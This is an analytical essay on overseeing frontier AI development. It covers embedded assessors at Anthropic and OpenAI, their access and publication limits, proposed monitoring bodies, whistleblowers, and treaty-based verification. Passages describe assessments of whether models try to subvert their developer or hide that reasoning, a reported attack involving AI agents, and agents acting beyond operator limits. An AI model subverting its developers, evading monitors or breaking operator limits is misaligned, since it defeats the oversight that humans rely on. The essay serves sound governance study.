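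| Disclosure of redactions | METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the three. Its six researchers there have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits their daily work better than their legal position, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

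The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users and a released one does not, its public report can cover only the released one. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company. That may help to correct a problem, but it does not warn the public.

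Transluce has tried to make up for some of this by disclosing the process. During the pilot, it can ask OpenAI for more access, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or directly to the board committee. Readers of the final report should therefore learn about some of the access OpenAI refused, though not what that access would have revealed.

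OpenAI's agreement with METR is narrower than Anthropic's. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and reports from the systems that monitored it. A second assessment, of the monitoring itself, still depends on agreement about its scope.

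Goodfire's work is closer to technical help for OpenAI than to outside monitoring. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. It could make the models safer without giving the public much independent evidence about the company. According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

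### Anthropic's three tiers

METR is so far the only assessor with the access to Anthropic described in the table. Anthropic is building a three-tier system in which organisations in the lower two tiers have fewer rights.

At the first tier, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Evaluators at the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those at the third tier also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to those at the second. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, the consulting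 firm, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

An evaluator's right to publish matters more to readers than how much access it has. Suppose ten evaluators each complete a first-tier review and the company approves seven for publication. The public can't know what the other three concluded, and may not know they exist. A favourable first-tier review is therefore weak evidence, even if the evaluator worked carefully. Silence from a second-tier evaluator is more informative, because the evaluator doesn't need permission to publish a worrying finding.

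Grading access can be reasonable. A specialist who checks one chapter on biological weapons doesn't need to read a company's whole codebase. AVERI, an auditing institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, also uses grades. Its framework defines four levels of assurance and ties credible audits to deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such levels would help readers tell a brief document review from a long investigation, provided every report states its level.

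The companies also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An assessor with employee-like access at several developers would be a very attractive target for thieves. This is a reason for assessors to use company laptops and work on site, but a much weaker reason to let the company decide which conclusions appear.

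### Who chooses the questions

A company that cannot alter a report can still influence it by choosing what it covers. OpenAI settled the scope of each assessment in advance, and acknowledged in a footnote that METR's would be "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

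OpenAI can reply that someone has to choose a starting point, and that its largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible one. Within that run METR will set its own priorities and decide what to search for. The company has also brought in four organisations with different methods, so that one may notice what another misses. Apollo's assignment is fairly demanding as well. It will test four claims:

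- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer
- strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable

The third claim is one that OpenAI might well get wrong, and checking it means looking at real use inside the company.

But none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety rules and promises, which Mowshowitz considers an evaluator's main job. That gap is hard to justify after the events of the summer. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Assessors with a mandate to read the incident records could report how many incidents there were, how serious they were, and how quickly the company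 told those affected.

The number of assessors also limits which questions they can investigate. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because reading the internal documents alone would take most of their time. Suzu Labs is a security vendor and Krell offers no measurements, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his claim. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

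A small team does better if it can choose a sample without warning. Bank examiners also check a sample of loans rather than reading every one. If six people can demand all the records from any week of agent activity, the company has to keep every week's records in order, since it doesn't know which week they will pick. If the company picks the week, they learn only about that week. Choosing what to examine is therefore more useful to a small team than getting a longer list of documents from the company.

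### If the company withdraws access

In most cases no law requires the companies to let these assessors in, although some legislators want to make independent checks mandatory. After an embarrassing report, a company could end a placement without breaking any agreement, just by declining to renew it. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months. The Hugging Face investigators could return to the site only because OpenAI invited them.

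Supporters answer that companies can no longer refuse access without drawing public scrutiny. Both chief executives made their promises in public, and journalists and former employees compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's words within a day or two of the announcement. If Anthropic now expelled METR, people would ask what METR had found. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI replied to critics, according to Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

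Publicity probably protects assessors against sudden expulsion. It offers less protection against a gradual loss of access, because no single slower approval or slightly narrower agreement is newsworthy. Transluce's promise to list the requests that OpenAI refused is a useful defence against this. If METR and Apollo published similar lists every few months, outsiders could see whether access was growing or shrinking.

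An assessor that wants to return also has a reason to go easy on the company. It may soften a conclusion that its contract allows it to publish, and outsiders would not know.

### Whether staff will talk

Employees can tell an assessor which records matter and what the records leave out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

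Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the assessors can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an engineer who has seen something troubling and wants to mention it without telling the company first.

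Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs and publish the fact if it found one. If the logs were inconclusive, Apollo would ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

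The rule has some merit. Employees can misremember or repeat rumours, and a formal statement puts the company on record, so a false one could badly damage it later. But following the rule also reveals to OpenAI what somebody has said. If only three people worked on the monitoring system, the company might easily guess who had said it. And readers could not tell whether a refusal meant that the claim was false, confidential, or true and embarrassing.

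These worries became more concrete in October, when OpenAI fired three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, the safety researchers Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

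Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed researchers or third parties. OpenAI disputed his characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them, and that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work. After the company announced those contracts in November, Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week there. He had asked colleagues why the talks were necessary, given what Altman had promised, and "nobody had a good answer".

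The public evidence does not settle why OpenAI dismissed them. The two accounts may also be compatible, because an employee who gives an evaluator more than the company has approved could be breaking a rule on sensitive information. Whether they are depends largely on whether the rules treat an embedded assessor as a colleague or an outsider. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, an employee who is not on the approved list and wants to report a problem to Apollo has to consider that the company might find out, a few weeks after three people who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs.

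## Proposals for a new private or multinational monitoring body

Epoch AI measures data centres and METR reads records at a few developers, so each covers only part of advanced AI development. Some people therefore want a permanent body whose main task is to track dangerous AI development and warn about it.

One reason for a new body is to monitor projects continuously. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute listed AGI projects in 2017 and again in 2020, so a project that began just after the first survey could stay off the list for three years. Another reason is to put more money into observation. *Building an civilisation scale OODA loop for the problem of AGI*, an essay from about 2017, divides the world's response to AGI into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and argues that few people were investing in observation while philosophy, strategy and technical research were all getting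 attention.

A standing body would also give companies somewhere to send urgent reports. OpenAI sent its report of the Medicare intrusion to a mailbox for public tips. A duty officer at a monitoring body might have reached the right minister within hours of receiving it, but could not have made OpenAI report the intrusion sooner.

The UN's scientific panel on AI also found that the institutions needed for independent assessments of capability and risk "remain embryonic", according to the Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. But adding another organisation could make things worse. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) want a new body themselves, but in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* they warn of many unconnected efforts, none of which gains enough traction.

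### The main designs

In 2017 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum whose members have a long-standing interest in AI risk, proposed an organisation to find out the current state of AGI research and inform its members. It would publish summaries and perhaps an AGI version of the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists use to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a more powerful body in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. He named it IAIA (International AI Agency) after the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. It would track projects close to building transformative AI and act to censure or shut down dangerous ones. Transformative AI means AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky invented IAIA for a scenario about a fictional company and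 left many details open.

The Global AI Observatory of Mulgan and colleagues would have six tasks:

- keep a standardised worldwide database of incidents
- register the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, and ideally set rules for access to models
- pool data on spending, locations and uses
- run working groups on the effects on jobs, education, media and health care
- offer governments policy options and model laws
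- publish an annual report with forecasts, mainly about technology likely to arrive within two or three years

The similarly named Global AGI Observatory has a narrower purpose. An expert panel proposed it in a report released on 28 May 2025 (The Millennium Project, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025). The panel's chair, Jerome Glenn, runs the Millennium Project, a futures think tank. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (The Millennium Project, *AGI governance*, 2025). The panel was convened by a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, who can make recommendations to the Assembly but cannot bind it (dw2, *Governance of the transition to AGI*, 2025).

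The forecaster Nuño Sempere and the software engineer Rai Sur have already founded Sentinel to pair a team that looks for signs of global catastrophe with a reserve team that would respond to them. A 2026 post on LessWrong proposes a network that links open records on companies, shipments, buildings, energy, hiring and water, an approach closer to how investigators look for money laundering.

| Design | Owner | Collection | Powers | Who receives the findings |
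|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking body of 2017 | Its members, presumably | People who follow current and emerging research | None | Members |
| IAIA as a charity | A private non-profit | Monitoring with the companies' permission | Recommendations and endorsements | Governments, and developers it considers cautious |
| IAIA as a treaty agency | Member states | Whatever the treaty allows | Possibly a right to authorise or order action | The same |
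| Global AI Observatory | Governments, scientific bodies and universities | Incident reports, a registry, pooled data, contributions from scientists and citizens | None over companies | Governments and the public |
| Global AGI Observatory | An independent body set up through the UN | Not specified in the recommendation | Warnings and guidance | UN member states |
| Forecasters with a response team | A small non-profit | News, sorted with the help of language models | None, but volunteers can act | The public and the response team |
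| Network of open records | Undecided | Public and commercial records, satellite data | None | Undecided |

### Private or multinational ownership

The 2017 suggestion was that the organisation should be "solution agnostic" and that a research institute would have a conflict of interest. An institute that works on one approach to AI safety has a reason to conclude that the world needs that approach. A members' organisation avoids this bias but may be biased against making information public, since members who pay for it may not want outsiders to get it free.

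A private body can start without a treaty, but according to Karnofsky, it can monitor a company only with the company's permission. The developers most worth watching may refuse, so a private IAIA could have detailed information about the careful companies and very little about the others.

Public ownership would bring easier access to officials and a stronger claim to speak for everyone, but also more political resistance. Mulgan and colleagues want governments to join alongside universities and scientific bodies, and member organisations to nominate the contributors, as they do for the UN's climate panel. They say the observatory would need to persuade the United States, China, Britain, the European Union and India, among others, that it fills a vital gap.

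The United States has objected even to the UN's scientific panel, which has no power over anyone. The US representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence, according to Inquirer. The panel reports that about 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers is in the United States. A multinational monitor without American cooperation would therefore have great difficulty learning about the most important companies.

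### Linking open records

Money laundering investigators look for patterns across many records that seem innocent individually. A newly registered company might lease a warehouse, split a large order of servers among several importers, apply for a bigger grid connection and advertise for data centre technicians. Each fact has an ordinary explanation, but together they suggest a data centre that someone wants to keep secret.

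Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 large building projects are under way and 10 are hidden AI data centres. One indicator, such as an unusual request for power, flags 90 per cent of the hidden sites and 5 per cent of the others. An analyst who relied on it alone would find 9 hidden sites among about 500 false alarms. If the analyst required three independent indicators of that quality to agree, the list would shrink to about 7 hidden sites and one false alarm.

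In practice the indicators are correlated, because an ordinary cloud data centre also imports servers, draws a lot of power and hires technicians. If 200 of the harmless projects are data centres like this and show all three signs, the analyst has about 7 hidden sites on a list of more than 200. That is still much better than a list of 10,000 projects, but someone has to investigate each entry.

The comparison with money laundering is also imperfect, because banks have a legal duty to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, which gives investigators information that criminals would rather hide. A private network would copy the investigators' methods of analysis but would not receive such reports. A builder could evade much of the network's monitoring by choosing a country that publishes little about companies or permits.

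The proposal is very raw, according to its author, and takes its examples of data sources from a chatbot. But some of the author's acquaintances in Ukraine have built a tool that searches the government's procurement website to estimate how much compute the country has. Such tools could be useful in individual countries long before anyone builds a worldwide network.

### Incidents and early research

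Public construction records contain little about accidents inside a company, so an incident database could help there. The existing AI Incident Database listed the Medicare breach only after officials had spoken publicly. The observatory's version would use a standard form to collect details of a system's purpose, training and evaluation. It would give earlier warning only if developers reported incidents promptly, and the 2023 proposal would not require them to.

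Mulgan and colleagues suggest that the observatory could also encourage whistleblowers with incentives like those the US government offers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, so an observatory that doesn't issue fines would need another way to fund rewards.

Early-stage research gives a monitor few incidents or buildings to find. The 2017 suggestion was to organise people to look at emerging work as well as the well-known parts of current AI. The OODA essay describes a different kind of observation, in which someone splits scientific work into gathering data, analysing it and thinking about the analysis, then measures how long people spend on each. The results would help estimate how much faster science would go if AI sped up the thinking. A monitor could do this without learning anyone's secrets, and the estimate would affect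 how much warning time to expect.

### Influence without legal powers

None of the proposed private bodies could order a company to stop. Karnofsky suggests that IAIA would instead rely mainly on "informal legitimacy", attracting leading experts and arguing so well that governments followed its recommendations by default. Legislatures could help by authorising governments in advance to act on a formal recommendation.

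Karnofsky also suggests that large compute providers could favour developers that IAIA endorses. This would give a charity some power without any new law. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, also invest in frontier developers or build frontier models themselves. They would sometimes have to turn away a company in which they had a large stake.

Legitimacy is also hard to earn. A body that warns of rare catastrophes has few chances to be proved right in public, and a warning that prevents a catastrophe may look like a false alarm. Such a body can build a record by forecasting smaller events. In a 2026 issue of its newsletter, Sentinel gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would adopt binding legislation or an executive order explicitly addressing AI risks by the end of the year. Readers can check that forecast once the year is over, and a few hundred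 like it would show how much to trust the forecasters. However, good forecasts about legislation are only modest evidence of skill at judging an unreleased model.

Sentinel's founders also want to act on their own warnings. They took inspiration from VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned pharmacies during the Covid-19 pandemic to find out which had vaccines, and published a better list than the official one. In an AI emergency, Sentinel's reserve team might alert decision-makers, build websites or pay engineers to write software that detects AI-generated propaganda.

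VaccinateCA is a better example for some AI emergencies than for others. It succeeded because pharmacists answered the phone and had no reason to hide their stock. Volunteers could probably help the public deal with a wave of automated fraud, but they could do little about a dangerous model inside a company's data centre except persuade someone with authority to act.

### Who should hear the warning

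A warning that AI has become dangerous also shows that it has become powerful, and Karnofsky worries that a government might respond by trying to deploy the most advanced systems before its rivals do. He wants whoever brings the warning to already know the officials well and understand how they are likely to react. He also thinks IAIA should sometimes share sensitive findings only with developers that are likely to be careful.

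That approach would give a private body a lot of influence over competition. Someone would have to decide which developers count as cautious, a question Karnofsky leaves open, and a company left off the list would suspect favouritism. His scenario also assumes that IAIA and the company it deals with are both trying to do what is best for humanity, and that each knows this about the other. In practice, developers and their assessors have bargained much harder than that.

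In *A Race Against Time*, Abeyagoonasekera (2025) describes Glenn's version of the observatory as a permanent, independent body that gives the UN's member states guidance in real time. An observatory that reports to all 193 members would have the opposite difficulty, because its warnings would be unlikely to stay secret. That is fine for a warning about an imminent cyberattack, but much less so for one that explains how a laboratory obtained a dangerous capability.

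### What already exists

Sentinel has built the forecasting half of its organisation. In 2024 it had four forecasters and software that sorted about two million news items a week. Its weekly newsletter had reached 108 issues by June 2026, according to Reletter's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*. The newsletter has much less information about the response team, which had ten members in 2024. The founders called that team unproven at the time. The forecasters also depend on what others disclose. For example, they reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found more evidence of their models' involvement in cyber breaches after the companies disclosed it.

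Parts of other proposed designs exist. When Mulgan and colleagues wrote in 2023, the OECD already followed national AI policies, Stanford published an annual AI Index and Singapore had a registry of AI systems. The Global AGI Observatory was still a recommendation in May 2026, when The Millennium Project (2026) listed it among topics the UN should discuss.

METR's work at Anthropic resembles the monitoring that a private IAIA would do with permission, but METR has no standing arrangement with governments for acting on what it finds. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, has defined a set of assurance levels, the lowest of which is close to the limited outside testing that developers already allow.

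The cost depends heavily on the design. Sentinel asked for a basic budget of $345,800 a year in 2024. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a research institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, roughly 35 times Sentinel's request. The institute would analyse incidents and study whether companies' safety frameworks constrain them in practice, but it would not need access to the companies' models.

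### How the UN panel differs from a monitor

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence reviews research rather than monitoring AI development itself. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members synthesise existing work in one annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can also issue thematic briefs and update the Assembly up to twice a year. Their mandate excludes military AI and gives them no right to inspect a developer or demand its records.

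The panel's standard of evidence also makes it too slow to act as a warning service. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

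A monitor would have had to respond while the attack was under way, before anyone had established whose agents were responsible. It might have told governments that AI agents were probably involved, stated how likely this was, and corrected itself a week later. Scientists who wait for consensus will raise fewer false alarms but will usually be too late to help in such an event. Ressa herself said that the evidence policymakers need often arrives too late.

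The panel's independence is also in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The General Assembly requires members to disclose such conflicts, but disclosure alone does not disqualify a member.

### Private investigators

A former police officer suggested an investigative agency aligned with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. The agency would give journalists, policymakers and police important information that is not public. The suggestion, posted on a forum for effective altruists, was not specifically about AI. One proposed use was to expose malevolent would-be leaders before they are powerful enough to deflect criticism.

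That use would be hard to keep fair, because the agency would investigate people for what its staff feared they might do later. The former officer also wondered how such an agency would choose its cases. If nobody else cares about a subject, uncovering the facts may change little.

Nobody appears to have published a full design for a private agency that would use secret methods to watch AI developers. A serious design would have to specify whether the agency's staff could pay informants, take jobs at a developer under false pretences or accept stolen files. It would also have to specify who approved each operation and what happened to information about people who turned out to have done nothing wrong.

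Investigators can still learn a good deal by lawful means, such as interviewing former employees, reading court files, tracing the owners of shell companies and visiting building sites. Their work would be useful to the network of open records, whose analysts would need someone to check the suspicious sites on their list.

### Confidential sources

Insiders can describe decisions that leave no public record, but they risk retaliation for speaking up. No general US federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, although state laws and industry-specific rules cover some of them, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act include protections for people at AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with such provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, The Information reports.

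The personal risks can be high. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, which will have made others more cautious.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) was set up in Berlin to help employees with concerns about AI development. Through its Third Opinion service, an employee can send a question anonymously without revealing confidential information. For instance, an engineer might ask whether a gap in monitoring would worry a security specialist. AIWI finds suitable experts, puts the question to them and returns their answers. If the engineer is still concerned, AIWI can arrange an introduction to specialist lawyers and help find money for legal costs.

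This design protects the employee, but it also keeps AIWI from being a monitor, because AIWI learns what people are worried about while trying not to receive the evidence. A monitor that collected the evidence would need lawyers, secure systems and staff who could judge technical claims, and its sources would face more risk.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 per cent were employees of the organisation they reported, and at least 90 per cent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. But the cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. A monitor should expect many tips from people who know much less because they saw only one document or heard something from a colleague.

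AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises 16 cases about AI companies from March 2025 to February 2026. Most concern how a company treated its users, staff or critics, and few reveal much about what an unreleased model could do. One of the more useful cases for a monitor came from eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released, which nobody could have learned from satellite images. METR, which had tested models for OpenAI, corroborated their account.

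Often only the developer holds the records that could confirm a claim, and it may have good reason to deny the story. Several sources are weaker evidence than they seem if they all heard the same account from one manager. A document is better evidence, but quoting from it can expose the person who supplied it. One of the 16 cases is a report that OpenAI gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and documents, then fed it news articles to find out which employees had seen the leaked information.

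That report relied on a single anonymous source. AIWI acknowledges in *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* that it did not ask the companies to corroborate any of the accounts. A monitor could pass an unconfirmed claim to an assessor inside the company, who might be able to check it against the company's records, but asking for those records could again point to the source.

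## The case for leaving it to governments

A private monitor needs a company that gives it access, an insider willing to take a risk, or publicly available evidence. People who would leave the work to governments argue that the most dangerous projects may offer none of these.

### An opponent with a state's budget

Much of the thinking about this threat comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers fear that AI much smarter than people would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. Two of them wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which gives their own views, not the institute's. It describes a scenario in which governments have agreed to limit AI development and one of them cheats. That government spends billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions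 more on evading detection. It also has some of the world's best hackers and full physical access to its own chips.

The two researchers want verification to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder for such an opponent. A forbidden training run might have to take more than a hundred times as long, so that three months of work became at least 25 years. A private group watching from outside could not make cheating nearly that hard. It might force the state to bury its data centre or divide the chips among several sites, which a government with billions to spend can afford.

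Cheating may not even require a large site. MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, could complete a run of that size in about five months. They would cost roughly $3 million at the 2025 price given in the draft and fit in a shipping container. Training today's best models takes far more computing, so a state trying to match them would still need a large site. But the draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

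A state can order a power company to hand over its records or send police to search a warehouse, while a non-governmental organisation can only ask for access. A state that intercepts another government's messages may also learn of a secret project at the budget stage, before there is any public evidence for outsiders to find.

A private monitor would also have trouble protecting itself, because it has no counter-intelligence service to find and stop spies. A hostile state could get an agent hired there, break into its computers, or leave forged documents where its researchers would find them. Thieves have already stolen a key from METR. Epoch AI publishes its method of recognising data centres so that readers can check its work, but a government hiding a data centre can read the method too.

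Intelligence agencies might still miss some secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes searching for them as unreliable even with a state's resources, because AI chips are probably too easy to hide among other computers, though a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. The report presents tracking chips from the factory as more promising, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Owners would have to register their chips, inspectors would count a random sample at each declared data centre, and cameras would show whether anyone moved them. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites through informants, hacking and analysis of the power grid.

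This is the best argument for governments because it depends more on legal authority than on the skill of spies. Only governments can put inspectors in chip factories, make chip owners register and stop exports to countries that refuse. However, the plan assumes that governments worldwide would have the kind of political will the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Millions of AI chips are also already in use, and the two researchers knew of no central register of their locations.

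### Intelligence in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows what governments might do with intelligence if they had the political will. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would run the verification. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

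Under Article X of the draft, each state would gather intelligence using its national technical means, such as reconnaissance satellites and signals interception, and the rest of its intelligence service. States would promise not to interfere with each other's technical means or deliberately hide things from them. This language comes from the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles.

Scher and colleagues think governments afraid of superintelligence would spy even though Article X doesn't oblige them to. They also think an international body with an adequate intelligence service of its own would be unprecedented. The technical body would instead have a division to receive the intelligence that states chose to send, along with declarations and inspection reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works partly this way, and has used satellite images and documents from member states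 in its investigation of Iran.

The draft is weaker on protecting sources. It requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so that each can reach its own conclusions. If an informant told an American agency about a hidden data centre in China, and the agency passed the report to the technical body, the body would have to pass it to China. The agency would probably either remove anything that might identify the informant, which could also remove the best evidence, or keep the report to itself. The draft's commentary mentions the "third party rule", under which nobody passes on shared intelligence without the permission of the agency that supplied it, but Article X makes no such exception for the United States and China.

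Whistleblowers would have the same problem. Scher and colleagues accept that national technical means could not detect every dangerous violation and that states may be unable to see inside their rivals' military facilities, so they rely on employees, contractors, suppliers and officials to report violations. States would have to forbid retaliation, treat secrecy agreements as void where they block such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The technical body could reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. But a Chinese engineer thinking of reporting a secret laboratory would also see that the body withholds nothing from Beijing. The draft does not provide for paying whistleblowers, because governments might see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

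If the information seems credible, a state can request a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Each country can face up to 20 inspections a year. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. The other country could then rely on its own intelligence and, as a last resort, on sabotage or a military strike, both of which the draft permits.

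The draft gives private monitors no formal role, though it lists open-source intelligence among the ways to locate chips. A charity's list of suspicious sites could be useful to the technical body because it contains no secrets. Any government could read it, check it and discuss it with the others.

### An agenda without a treaty

Governments can start intelligence work without waiting for an agreement with China. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and Matheny, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies should assess what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced AI. It separates this from testing whether a company's product is safe. An AI developer has a commercial reason to test its product, but little reason to imagine how a hostile army might train a model of its own. It also lacks the secret information about enemies that this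 work requires.

The boldest suggestion is that governments should deliberately have dangerous models built under very tight security, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous viruses. This could help to develop defences, and would also show what signs would reveal such a project. For example, if a model designed to help make biological weapons needed unusual laboratory data, intelligence agencies could watch for attempts to obtain it. Other people would probably not trust a charity with this work.

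Zelikow and colleagues wanted a small coalition built around the American and British AI safety institutes, under civilian leadership. A larger group of countries that supply AI hardware could cooperate on controls, and China could join the wider scientific discussions. They thought arms control was a poor model for the time being, because the United States and the Soviet Union had taken 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement and because companies now control AI.

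That last point also weakens the claim that only governments can monitor AI development. The essay concedes that no public institution in the free world will soon match the companies' money, staff and knowledge, so the companies would have to do most of it. Governments would contribute secret intelligence and legal authority. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already gives the president broad power to obtain information from companies.

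The essay called for massive action in 2025. Some of the links it recommended between civilian institutes and intelligence agencies existed by late 2026, but the American institute was still small and had no permanent head. It is unknown whether any government has built dangerous models to study them, since any that did would almost certainly classify the work.

### State monitors in 2026

The British government was among the first to set up an institute for testing advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. It is part of the science ministry, but the government had connected it to the security services by 2024. Adam Beaumont, previously the AI chief at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became its interim director in October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. When Zelikow and colleagues wrote, such institutes had modest legal powers and tested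 unreleased models with the companies' permission. Like METR, the British institute relied on that permission, but it could compare what it learned with secret intelligence.

Its American counterpart is in more trouble. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) got its present name after the president ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that it has stopped publishing regular safety assessments, and that Congress began asking why in August. A director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Officials have also asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so these details need more caution than an official statement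 would.

CAISSI still does some public work, such as helping the company Scale AI develop a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran the test on roughly 30 models, which usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be risky. Such a test is useful for judging products, but it does not help find a secret project.

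In October CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the American cyber defence agency published ten practices for developers whose AI agents go out of control. The practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant action without instruction and breaks the limits its operator set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes cases where an attacker has tricked the agent. The agencies also define near misses, so that developers can report events that almost became incidents.

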